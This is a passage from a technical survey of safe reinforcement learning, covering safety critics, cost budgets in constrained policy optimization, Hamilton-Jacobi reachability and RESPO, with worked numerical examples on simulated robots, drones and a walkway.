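The designer has to choose ε and the safety discount during pre-training, because tuning them on the real task would cause the failures the method is meant to prevent.

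### Whose future failures?

A failure probability depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. Early in training, when its actions are almost random, the arm might lift the carton gently and then jerk it sideways and spill it. If the critic learns from the actions recorded in old data, it will give the gentle lift a high failure probability because of the jerk that followed. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted varied data, including failures, but didn't want the critic to predict the failures of policies the agent had already abandoned.

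Their solution is to train the critic on the behaviour of the masked policy, which can take only actions the critic allows. After each round of policy training, the agent runs several episodes under the mask, and the critic learns from a small buffer of these recent episodes. The critic should then rate the gentle lift as safe, because the mask would block the jerk.

This makes the definition circular, since the mask depends on the critic and the critic on the mask. This caused trouble early in training, when the critic rated most actions as dangerous and the mask rejected many safe ones. The implementation therefore departs from the theory by sampling the next action for the learning target from the policy without the mask, though it still collects episodes with the masked policy. The resulting estimate is closer to the risk the agent would run without the mask. That should usually be higher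 than the risk it runs with the mask, but the gap should shrink as the policy learns to propose allowed actions.

Some excess caution at the start can be useful. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a safety critic on recorded data from robots with varying dynamics, then adapted it to a new robot using a much smaller dataset. Most of the recordings contained failures, so the critic began by overestimating danger. Luo and colleagues considered this desirable because it prevents early failures and fades as the critic learns from the new policy. MESA cut violations by up to half in unfamiliar conditions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues go further and build the caution into the loss. The initial overestimate fades only if the critic keeps learning, however, and the critic in SQRL learns only during pre-training, so it has to lose its excess caution then. Using a simulated walking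 robot, Srinivasan and colleagues compared pre-training with and without updating the critic on fresh episodes as the robot practised. With these updates, the robot fell less often in pre-training and earned significantly more reward in fine-tuning, which they attributed to a less pessimistic critic.

### Lava pits, a walking robot and a cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. In the second, a four-legged robot that has practised walking at 0.3 metres per second has to learn to walk at 0.4 without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand has to turn a cube further than it did in practice, without dropping it.

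"Learning to be Safe: Deep RL with a Safety Critic" compared SQRL with plain SAC and four methods designed for safety. Two of these aimed to avoid low returns, one by optimizing the predicted worst case and the other by combining several value networks. A third added a constraint to the policy's objective, and the fourth penalized estimated risk, following Geibel and Wysotzki. All the methods went through the same two phases.

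With SQRL, the agent in the lava task fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes while learning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than any other method, although plain SAC turned it better. The walking robot learned faster and more steadily with the critic, since plain SAC kept trying new policies that made the robot fall and ended the episode early.

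These are good results, but the rates leave out failures during pre-training, which lasted half a million steps for the walking robot. The method moves many failures to a setting where they do little harm. Its overall benefit depends on whether such a setting exists and how closely it resembles the real task. In these experiments the two were close: the real task used the same robot and a somewhat harder goal.

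Srinivasan and colleagues tested thresholds (ε) of 0.05 and 0.2 on the lava task. With 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits. The threshold affects how much risk the agent takes, but 0.2 isn't a 20% chance of falling, because the critic discounts future falls. The safety discount in this task was 0.65, so a fall that is certain to happen in four steps has a value of 0.65⁴, or about 0.18, which is below the 0.2 threshold and so is allowed. With a threshold of 0.05, a certain fall is allowed if it is at least seven steps away.

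The value rises as a fall gets closer, so the agent can still be safe if it can escape from a few steps away. The discount and the threshold together therefore work much like the fear radius. For the walking robot, with a discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1, the critic would block actions certain to end in a fall only in the last six steps before it. A designer who sets the discount this low has to check that six steps are enough to recover.

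### Would a classifier do?

Srinivasan and colleagues didn't train a plain classifier because, in their view, supervised learning could predict the safety label of a single time step, but estimating the probability of failure over the whole future requires bootstrapping. This is true only if the labels describe single steps. A fear model's labels already cover several steps, and a designer could also wait until the end of an episode and label every step in it 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it didn't.

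Such a classifier has the same target as an undiscounted safety critic. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, prove the equivalent result for robots that succeed or fail at a task. They show that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error against the final outcome is the policy's value function. This is because the best prediction of a 0 or 1 outcome, under squared error, is its average given what has happened so far. The classifier can also match a discounted critic if a step that came k steps before a failure is labelled γᵏ instead of 1.

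Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a classifier of this kind to find the starting situations in which an agent was most likely to fail. One agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after being trained for 300,000. Collecting enough falls to train a classifier would have taken many more episodes than training the agent did. They therefore used episodes from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, and gave the classifier the stage of training as an additional input. Using the classifier, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. In a driving simulator, they needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

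The additional input is another way to specify whose failures to predict. It lets the classifier learn from an early agent that fails often without predicting that the final agent will fail as often. However, this works only if the final agent fails in similar ways, and the classifier may still get the final agent's overall failure rate wrong. Uesato and colleagues point out that an error in the overall rate doesn't matter much for finding failures, where only the ranking of situations counts. It would matter for an action filter, which compares the estimate with a fixed threshold.

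### What each method costs

Labels from finished episodes are unbiased, but they contain very little information when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of 1% with a standard error one tenth that size requires about 10,000 episodes from the same situation. Estimating a probability of one in 110,000 with the same relative error requires about 11 million.

Bootstrapping can need less data because it combines evidence from different episodes. Suppose the arm has used an unusual grip in ten episodes, each time moving on to an ordinary carrying position and finishing without a spill. In 1,000 other episodes that passed through the same carrying position, 50 ended in a spill. The estimated risk of the unusual grip is zero with outcome labels and about 5% with bootstrapping. The bootstrapped estimate is more plausible, provided that the description of the carrying position includes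 everything relevant. If the grip also leaves the carton slightly loose and the state doesn't record this, the bootstrapped estimate leaves out relevant evidence from the ten episodes.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) measured this advantage for systems with a finite number of states. In one example, a system moves between neighbouring positions in a row, and the task is to estimate the probability that it reaches the far end before the near one. This can be extremely unlikely even though each single move is not. The amount of data needed to estimate the probability from finished episodes grew exponentially with the number of positions. Cheng and Weare prove that, under certain conditions, the amount needed with bootstrapping grows no faster than the cube of that number.

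One of these conditions is that the data include enough examples starting from every position. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting positions from the system's natural behaviour, in which some positions hardly ever occur, the error of bootstrapping grew exponentially too. With 80 positions, the method usually gave no answer. This is a serious limitation for safety critics, because an agent that avoids danger produces this kind of data. Pre-training with risky actions, as in SQRL, helps to supply the missing examples.

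Cheng and Weare also stored their values in a table and solved for all of them at once. A neural network trained step by step adds a bias, because each target contains the network's own errors. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show how large this bias can be. They pushed a simulated humanoid robot off balance and trained networks to predict the worst moment still to come, which is a measure of safety but not a probability. Among states from which the robot went on to fail, the network trained with one-step bootstrapping rated 49% as safe, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on the outcomes of whole episodes. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, and one-step bootstrapping spreads information slowly, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

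Their own method is a compromise that follows the recorded episode for a random number of steps, about 100 on average, before bootstrapping. This reduced the share of missed failures to 0.2%. On a physical robot, the critic missed 45% of failures with one-step bootstrapping and 20% with either the compromise or whole episodes. Cheng and Weare likewise got their lowest error from an intermediate length, about 30 steps, in a version of their example where the system moved less often.

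Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They predicted whether robots controlled by large pretrained models would complete their tasks. With every model they tested, bootstrapped predictions scored better than a classifier trained on outcomes. The two results may be compatible. After a push, the humanoid's state largely determines whether it will fall, so outcome labels contain little noise. Early in a long manipulation task, the same situation can end in success or failure, and bootstrapping averages over more of that randomness.

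Unfinished episodes are another problem for outcome labels. If a time limit stops the arm while the carton is wobbling, the episode has no outcome, and labelling it as safe would make the estimate too low. Survival analysis has the same problem with patients who leave a study early. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard handle unfinished episodes by mixing observed outcomes with bootstrapped predictions, which can continue from the last recorded state. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that a robot still upright at the end of an episode would stay upright, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

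A better argument for bootstrapping than the one Srinivasan and colleagues give is that old data remain useful for judging new behaviour. An outcome label describes the policy that produced the episode, so it becomes outdated when the policy changes. A one-step target needs only the recorded transition and can take the next action from the current policy. Targets that follow the recording for 100 steps lose much of this benefit. The comparisons by Cheng and Weare, Chen and colleagues, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues don't test this advantage, because they all evaluate a fixed policy.

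## Setting a cost budget or a hard limit

A safety critic treats all failures alike and stops counting after the first. That suits a spilled carton, but a robot may bump into furniture several times in one run, and some bumps are harder than others. A cost value function adds all of them up. The designer assigns each step a cost c of zero or more, and a network learns

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, c + \gamma\, Q_c^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

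This is the ordinary Bellman equation with cost in place of reward. Unlike SQRL's equation, it has no factor that sets later values to zero after a failure. If a robot scrapes along a wall for ten steps at a cost of 1 per step, the value at first contact is about 9.6 with γ = 0.99.

Policy training mostly uses differences between these values. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is Q_c(s, a) minus V_c(s), where V_c(s) is the policy's average cost from state s. If the arm averages 3 units of cost from some position and a fast swing would incur 5, the swing has a cost advantage of 2.

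### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the budget, not just the last one. The difficulty is that the agent has no data from a policy it hasn't tried yet. Their method, CPO, predicts the cost of a new policy π′ from data collected with the old policy π:

$$J_c(\pi') \approx J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\; a\sim\pi'}\left[A_c^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

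The average runs over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy would take there. The formula would be exact if the states also came from the new policy. It is therefore accurate only while both policies visit much the same states, so CPO keeps each update inside a trust region, a limit δ on how far the action probabilities may move on average. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its average cost and its advantages for reward and cost.
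2. The algorithm approximates predicted reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, and the change in action probabilities as a quadratic one.
3. It solves this simplified problem for the update with the largest gain in reward that stays within both the budget and the trust region. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier, which CPO calculates afresh in every round.
4. If no update in the trust region can meet the budget, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.
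5. It checks the proposed update against the original estimates and shortens it until they satisfy the limits.

Suppose the budget is 25, the policy's average cost is 30, and the largest allowed step can cut that cost by 3. No allowed step can meet the budget, so CPO uses this update only to reduce cost. Once the cost is down to 27, the next step can meet the budget, with a little room left to improve reward.

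Because of the approximations, an update can still exceed the budget, though Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the excess. As a safety margin, they also added to the cost at each step a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This model is effectively a fear model used within a budget. The policies came close to the true limit without this addition, and kept almost exactly to it when it was included.

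In the main test of CPO, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower zone. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. A Lagrangian method usually finished within the limit, but its cost moved above and below it during training. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method looked safe until about round 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Fixed penalties did worse on this task. With a penalty weight of 1, the robots had enormous costs, and with a weight of 5, they never earned any reward.

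### PPO-Lagrangian

Most papers now compare new methods with PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms Ray and colleagues tested in their benchmark. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps updates small in a simpler way than CPO. Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, the training objective offers no further gain for pushing it the same way. A round of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows:

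1. The agent runs the current policy and records its average cost, J_c.
2. It updates one value network for reward and one for cost, and uses them to estimate both advantages.
3. It takes several small steps that increase the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, stopping early if the policy has moved too far.
4. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small learning rate.

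The multiplier λ carries over from one round to the next, so it reacts late. Suppose η is 0.01, the budget is 25, and the agent's average cost is 35. λ then grows by 0.1 per round. If λ starts at 0 and must reach 2 before the agent changes its behaviour, the agent exceeds the budget for 20 rounds. Once the cost falls to 25, λ stays constant, and it decreases only while the cost is below 25. The agent therefore often alternates between too much risk and too much caution.

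*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) shortens the delay by adding a second term to λ, proportional to the current excess, that disappears once the policy is within budget. It divides this term by the squared slope of the cost with respect to the network's weights. This makes the correction smaller where a small change in the weights alters the cost a lot, which reduces overshooting.

They compared twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later collection in the style of Safety Gym, with a budget of 25 cost units per episode. For five of the tasks, the table gives average return before the slash and average cost after it.

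| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

The two older methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, still earn competitive returns on most tasks, but neither reliably keeps to the budget. CPO exceeded it on Hopper, CarGoal and PointGoal, and its cost reached 33.3 on CarButton. When PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget, it was usually by less than two units, though its cost reached 30.5 on Swimmer. CPO's result is disappointing because its more elaborate updates were supposed to control costs more tightly. New methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still build on its update rule.

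CSPO stayed within budget on all nine tasks, but Belouadah and colleagues chose the strength of its correction separately for walking and navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, at least three other methods also met the budget and earned about 40% more reward than CSPO.

### What a budget of 25 allows

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and its average cost per episode must not exceed 25. A policy with 25 contact steps in every episode meets this budget. So does a policy with no contact in nine episodes out of ten and 250 contact steps in the tenth. A designer would probably strongly prefer one of these policies to the other, but the budget doesn't distinguish between them.

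The budget limits how often extreme costs occur. Because costs can't be negative, an average of 25 means that at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. But the budget barely constrains how often the robot touches anything. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and costs average exactly 25, the share of episodes with some contact could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

The average also includes different starting positions. If a robot incurs no cost when it starts in open space and a cost of 50 when it starts among obstacles, and both starts are equally common, its average is 25 and it meets the budget. Discounting also gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

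The budget is a maximum failure probability only if an episode can incur a cost of 1 at most once, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's set-up. A budget of 25 would then have no effect, since no policy could exceed it. If the robot must continue after a collision, the designer can assign a cost to the first collision only, but the state must then record whether one has already happened. Otherwise the same state would sometimes have a cost of 1 and sometimes 0, and the network could not distinguish the two cases.

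A budget makes sense for harm that accumulates, such as wear on a joint. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to using one for collisions. A car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, but a budget limits average cost, which spreads one dangerous moment over the whole trip.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the budget to zero in PPO-Lagrangian and got few violations but almost no reward. The multiplier's update rule explains why. With d = 0, the excess J_c − d can never be negative, so λ can never fall. Every accidental contact, including those no policy could have prevented, permanently increases the weight on cost, until cost outweighs reward.

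### Limiting the worst moment

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, offers a different way to set a hard limit. It asks from which states a system can stay out of a forbidden region. The designer supplies a margin h(s), which is negative while the state is safe, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. Yu and colleagues use a drone that must keep its height z between 0.5 and 1.5, so

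$$h(s) = \max\{\,0.5 - z,\; z - 1.5\,\}$$

At a height of 1.4 the margin is −0.1, and at 1.7 it is 0.2. The reachability value function is the largest margin still to come:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t\ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

If this value is zero or less, the drone will never leave the permitted band. Suppose the drone flies at heights of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.3, and the episode then ends. The margins are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, so the values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The drone is inside the band in the first two states, but their positive values show that it will leave the band later.

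The worst moment is either now or later, and this gives the safety Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the safest action:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\{\,h(s),\; \min_a V_h^*(s')\,\}$$

The states where V_h* is zero or less form the largest feasible set, from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Each policy has its own feasible set, which can't be larger.

A state can be safe now and still lie outside the feasible set. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an object whose position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5, and which can accelerate or brake by at most 0.5. At position 4, moving outwards at speed 2, the object is within both limits, but even at full braking it needs a distance of 4 to stop, which takes it to position 8. It can stop in time from position 4 only if its outward speed is at most 1.

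An agent can't simply learn the safety Bellman equation by bootstrapping. Suppose every estimate starts at 5, higher than any real margin. Each update takes the larger of h(s) and 5, so the estimates remain at 5 for ever. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discounted version:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{\,h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\,\}$$

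Mixing in some of the present margin ensures that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ. As with rewards, 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the run ends now, in which case the present margin is the worst one left because no others follow.

Fisac and colleagues checked the values they learned against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that the older approach, which divides the state space into a grid, becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions.

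### Why a yes/no signal is a poor margin

The equation accepts any h, so a designer could set it to −1 in every safe state and 1 in a catastrophe that ends the episode. If a catastrophe is then certain in k steps, the discounted value works out as

$$V(s) = -1 + 2\gamma^k$$

SQRL's critic would give γᵏ for the same state, so the reachability value only changes the scale. Both depend only on the number of steps left before the catastrophe. The discount also puts the boundary in the wrong place. With γ = 0.99, V is negative when the catastrophe is 69 or more steps away, so a state counts as feasible even though the catastrophe is unavoidable. Moving γ closer to 1 means this error begins more steps before the catastrophe, but it also makes learning slower.

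A signed distance to failure gives the agent more information than a yes/no signal. When the drone drifts from the middle of its band towards the ceiling, its margin rises from −0.5 towards zero, so the agent can learn how close its actions bring it to the limit even if it never crosses it. A yes/no signal is the same for every flight that stays inside the band.

The distance is just as useful after a limit has been crossed. Ganai, Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the moving object, using a cost of 1 outside the limits and 0 inside. A reachability policy that started outside the feasible set did not head back. Its value function was at or near 1 everywhere out there, so it did not rate any action as better than another.

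But a good margin isn't always available. For the milk carton, the designer could use the tilt minus the angle at which the carton tips over. A margin for losing a life in a video game is harder to define. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider continuous margins unavailable in most practical applications and use a two-valued h. They prove that their method still recognizes doomed states if γ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that failure follows from a doomed state within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, and that the range of outcomes predicted by their learned model always includes the real one. A yes/no signal can therefore identify the feasible set in principle, but it helps the agent find that set much less than a margin would.

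### Earning reward inside the feasible set

Fisac and colleagues train policies only for safety. Such a policy would keep the drone near the middle of its band and never do any work. Yu and colleagues instead maximize reward subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state in the largest feasible set. From other starting states, where a violation is unavoidable, they minimize the worst violation.

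The condition applies to each state separately, so a network outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each one. In a feasible state, λ(s) settles at a finite level. In an infeasible state, where no policy can satisfy the condition, λ(s) rises to a preset cap and reward stops mattering. The agent can therefore train without knowing the feasible set in advance.

For the moving object, the learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. The drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted band. It learned to track the circle accurately inside the band, and by the end of training it had stopped violating the limits. With a Lagrangian method that used summed costs, the drone followed the circle more closely but flew out of bounds. With another method, which relied on a hand-designed function to keep it away from the limits, the drone was also safe but only moved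 horizontally.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent becomes safe only after training has converged. Early in training, it commits more violations because it explores the edge of the feasible set. The learned values can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues' humanoid critics estimated this same worst moment, and when trained with one-step bootstrapping, they missed about half of the failures.

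### Random dynamics and RESPO

The method of Yu and colleagues assumes that an action always has the same result. Suppose instead that gusts of wind make the outcome random, and that from some state the worst future margin is 0.3 in half of all flights and −0.5 in the other half. The average is −0.1, which looks safe, even though half the flights leave the band. Requiring every possible flight to stay inside the band could leave hardly any feasible states, because of rare strong gusts.

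RESPO, the method of Ganai, Gong and colleagues, estimates the probability of ever violating the limit:

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\{\,\mathbb{1}[s \text{ violates the limit}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\,\}$$

The maximum causes no problem here because its first term is either 0 or 1. If the state violates the limit, the maximum is 1, and otherwise it is the average value over next states. This is the safety critic's equation without discounting or an action input. Training multiplies the next value by a discount factor just below 1, so the learned estimate p(s) is somewhat lower than the true probability.

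For the constraint itself, they return to an ordinary cost value function with costs of zero or more. They prove that V_c^π(s) is zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever from s. If the policy never violates the limit, every cost is zero, and so is their sum. Conversely, because costs can't be negative, their expected sum is zero only if every cost is zero. A policy's feasible set is therefore the set of states where its cost value is zero, even with random dynamics and without a signed distance function. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also connects sums with reachability, using a summed cost whose value is negative exactly in the states that can reach a target region.

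The result holds only when the cost value is exactly zero. A value of 0.01 could mean a tiny violation every time or a serious one very rarely. A trained network seldom outputs exactly zero, so a practical test has to allow some tolerance, which is a small budget.

RESPO combines the two estimates in one objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-p(s)\big)\big(V^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big) - p(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\Big]$$

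The policy maximizes reward under a zero-cost constraint where p is 0, and only minimizes future cost where p is 1. The update to λ is also weighted by 1 − p, so doomed states hardly raise it. This slows the runaway growth in λ that hurt PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget.

Summing costs also encourages the agent to recover after a violation. Suppose the drone is bound to overshoot its ceiling by 0.2. If only the worst violation counts, staying 0.2 above the ceiling is as good as coming back down. With summed costs, each extra step above the ceiling adds to the total. Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective re-enters the feasible set whenever possible, provided the dynamics are predictable and γ is close enough to 1.

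The estimate p is supposed to describe the safest policy, not the current one, so it has to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. Changing its learning rate by a factor of 10 in either direction cut reward by about half. With a change by a factor of 100, the agent received almost no reward.

The RESPO paper compares its method with seven other safe methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method and nine million steps per run. On HalfCheetah, where a running robot must not go back past a line, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods and had no violations. On PointButton, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but committed over three times as many violations. On DroneCircle, which had 5% random noise, PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward but committed several times as many violations as RESPO.

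The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is weaker evidence than two other tests, because that method was given a positive budget and used it, as intended. In the first test, PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget earned almost no reward, as described above. In the second, Ganai, Gong and colleagues added RESPO's probability estimate to the method of Yu and colleagues but kept that method's worst-violation value, and costs stayed very high. RESPO therefore seems to need both the probability estimate and the summed cost.

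Budget methods have improved since then. In 2026 results from Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO earned 12% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on PointButton at nearly the same cost. None of the twelve algorithms they tested was a reachability method, so the results don't show whether RESPO would keep its lead.

Xue and colleagues extended the reachability approach to recorded data with few or no violations. Such data are common because operators stop a robot before it hits something. The last recorded states look safe, although the robot was moving too fast to stop by itself. Xue and colleagues had a large language model write a cost function from a description of what was forbidden, and used a learned model of the robot to simulate the missing collisions. When the data contained only safe behaviour, adding these simulated failures to existing methods improved their safety performance by more than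 400%.

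## Checking whether the estimates measure the same thing

Fear models, safety critics and cost value functions come from different lines of research, but their equations look alike. If a catastrophe ends the episode, one random number is enough to compare them. The hitting time T is the number of steps until the first catastrophe, and it is infinite if there is none. T varies from one attempt to the next because the policy and the world are both partly random. Each estimate is the average of a weight w that depends only on T:

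$$D_w(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(T) \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

For a fear model with radius k, the weight is 1 if T is at most k and 0 otherwise, so the average is the probability of a catastrophe within k steps. For a safety critic, the weight is γᵀ. In the Bellman equation of Srinivasan and colleagues, a catastrophe has value 1 and each step before it multiplies the value by γ. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) proves that the average of γᵀ is the only bounded solution of this equation. For the undiscounted risk of Geibel and Wysotzki, the weight is 1 for every finite T.

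So these three estimates summarize the same distribution of hitting times. They differ only in how much a late catastrophe counts.

### A robot on a walkway

Suppose a robot patrols a raised walkway. From the middle, A, it drifts to the edge, B, with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays at A. From B, it falls with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to A. A fall ends the episode.

A robot at B can fall on its next step, with probability 0.2, or return to A, drift back and fall later. Adding up all the routes that take at most five steps gives 0.245. The critic's values come from two Bellman equations:

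$$V(B) = \gamma\,\big(0.2 + 0.8\,V(A)\big), \qquad V(A) = \gamma\,\big(0.1\,V(B) + 0.9\,V(A)\big)$$

With γ = 0.9, V(B) is 0.273. The undiscounted risk is 1, because a robot that keeps drifting back to the edge will eventually fall. Starting from B, it falls after 45 steps on average.

| Estimate | Weight | Value at B | Value at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear model, radius 5 | 1 if T ≤ 5 | 0.245 | 0.073 |
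| Safety critic, γ = 0.9 | 0.9ᵀ | 0.273 | 0.129 |
| Safety critic, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵀ | 0.705 | 0.641 |
| Undiscounted risk | 1 if T is finite | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are correct, but they would lead to different decisions. With a danger limit of 0.26, the robot would be allowed at B under the fear model but not under the critic in the second row. The undiscounted risk gives no reason to prefer A to B, because the robot will eventually fall from either.

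### A critic is an average of fear models

The fear model and the safety critic are more closely related than the table suggests. A safety critic equals a weighted average of fear models of every radius:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k\, \Pr(T \le k)$$

The proof uses the sum of the powers of γ from γᵀ onwards, which is γᵀ/(1 − γ). So γᵀ equals (1 − γ) times this sum, and both are zero if T is infinite. The sum includes γᵏ exactly when T ≤ k, so averaging over T multiplies each γᵏ by the probability that T ≤ k, which is the output of a fear model with radius k.

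The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1 and shrink as the radius grows. With γ = 0.9, about half the weight falls on radii of six steps or fewer, and 11% on radii above 20. Long radii still matter on the walkway because the probability of a fall keeps rising with the radius. About 71% of B's value of 0.273 comes from radii above five.

The weights are also the probabilities of a random stopping time. If the episode stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the robot did, the critic's value would be the probability that the robot falls before the episode stops. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove the complementary result, that their discounted safety value is the probability that no violation happens before such a stop. Before there were safety critics, *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*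 (2009) used the same kind of stopping time for a controller that has to reach one set of states before another. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out the limitation that the chance of stopping is the same in every state and after every action. That isn't true of a real patrol that ends when the battery runs out.

The conversion works in only one direction. Suppose a robot in state X is certain to fall in exactly ten steps, while a robot in state Y has a 38.7% chance of falling on the next step and is safe for ever if it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, the critic rates both states 0.349. A fear model with radius 5 gives 0 for X and 0.387 for Y, and the undiscounted risks are 1 and 0.387. As Simsir and colleagues note, a low value can mean that a violation is unlikely or that it is far away. A designer would want to treat X and Y differently,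 since in X there is still time to act. A single critic doesn't determine the distribution of T, although critics for every discount factor together would.

### How far discounting lowers the probability

Since γᵀ is never above 1, a discounted critic can only understate the probability of a catastrophe. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a lower limit as well. If the episode lasts at most H steps and P is the probability of the event, then

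$$\gamma^H P \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right] \;\le\; P$$

For an episode of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the critic's value is between 37% and 100% of the true probability. With γ = 0.9, the lower limit is less than 0.003% of the true probability, so the value is almost useless for estimating the chance of failure over the whole episode. With γ = 0.7, the value at B would be 0.157, which is less than the risk of falling on the next step, because even an immediate fall counts for only 0.7.

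*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that the discounted value approaches the undiscounted probability as γ approaches 1. The convergence is slow on the walkway, where the value at B is 0.705 with γ = 0.99 and 0.957 with γ = 0.999.

Discounting lowers the estimated probability of the outcome being predicted, so the agent looks safer than it is when that outcome is failure and less capable than it is when the outcome is success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal safely. A fixed discount made its estimates too pessimistic, and a compensation factor removed much of the pessimism. A safety critic predicts failure, so its correction would need to make the estimates more pessimistic.

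Designers accept this distortion because undiscounted critics, like the undiscounted reachability function, can get stuck at their starting values. If the robot always steps back safely from B, its true risk is 0, but without a discount the Bellman equations require only that A and B have the same value. If both estimates start at 0.5, they stay there. With γ = 0.9, the only solution is 0 for both. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024) keeps the undiscounted equation for deterministic systems. All but one of that equation's solutions correspond to regions where the agent can stay safe for ever, and the algorithm uses states known to be safe to rule out the spurious one.

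### Whose future, and after which action

The distribution of T depends on the policy. Suppose the robot falls from B 20% of the time because it chooses at random between stepping back and turning on the spot. Stepping back always reaches A, while turning ends in a fall 40% of the time and otherwise reaches A. The safest policy always steps back, so T is infinite and every value in the table drops to 0. The undiscounted risk at B is 1 under the random policy and 0 under the safest one, a larger difference than any caused by the choice of weight.

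A critic that takes an action as input gives the two moves different values. With γ = 0.9 and the random policy, the turn gets 0.430 and the step back gets 0.116, which average to the 0.273 in the table. The step back's value is above 0 because the calculation has the robot keep choosing at random whenever it returns to the edge. A danger threshold of 0.1 would therefore rule out even the step back, which is perfectly safe.

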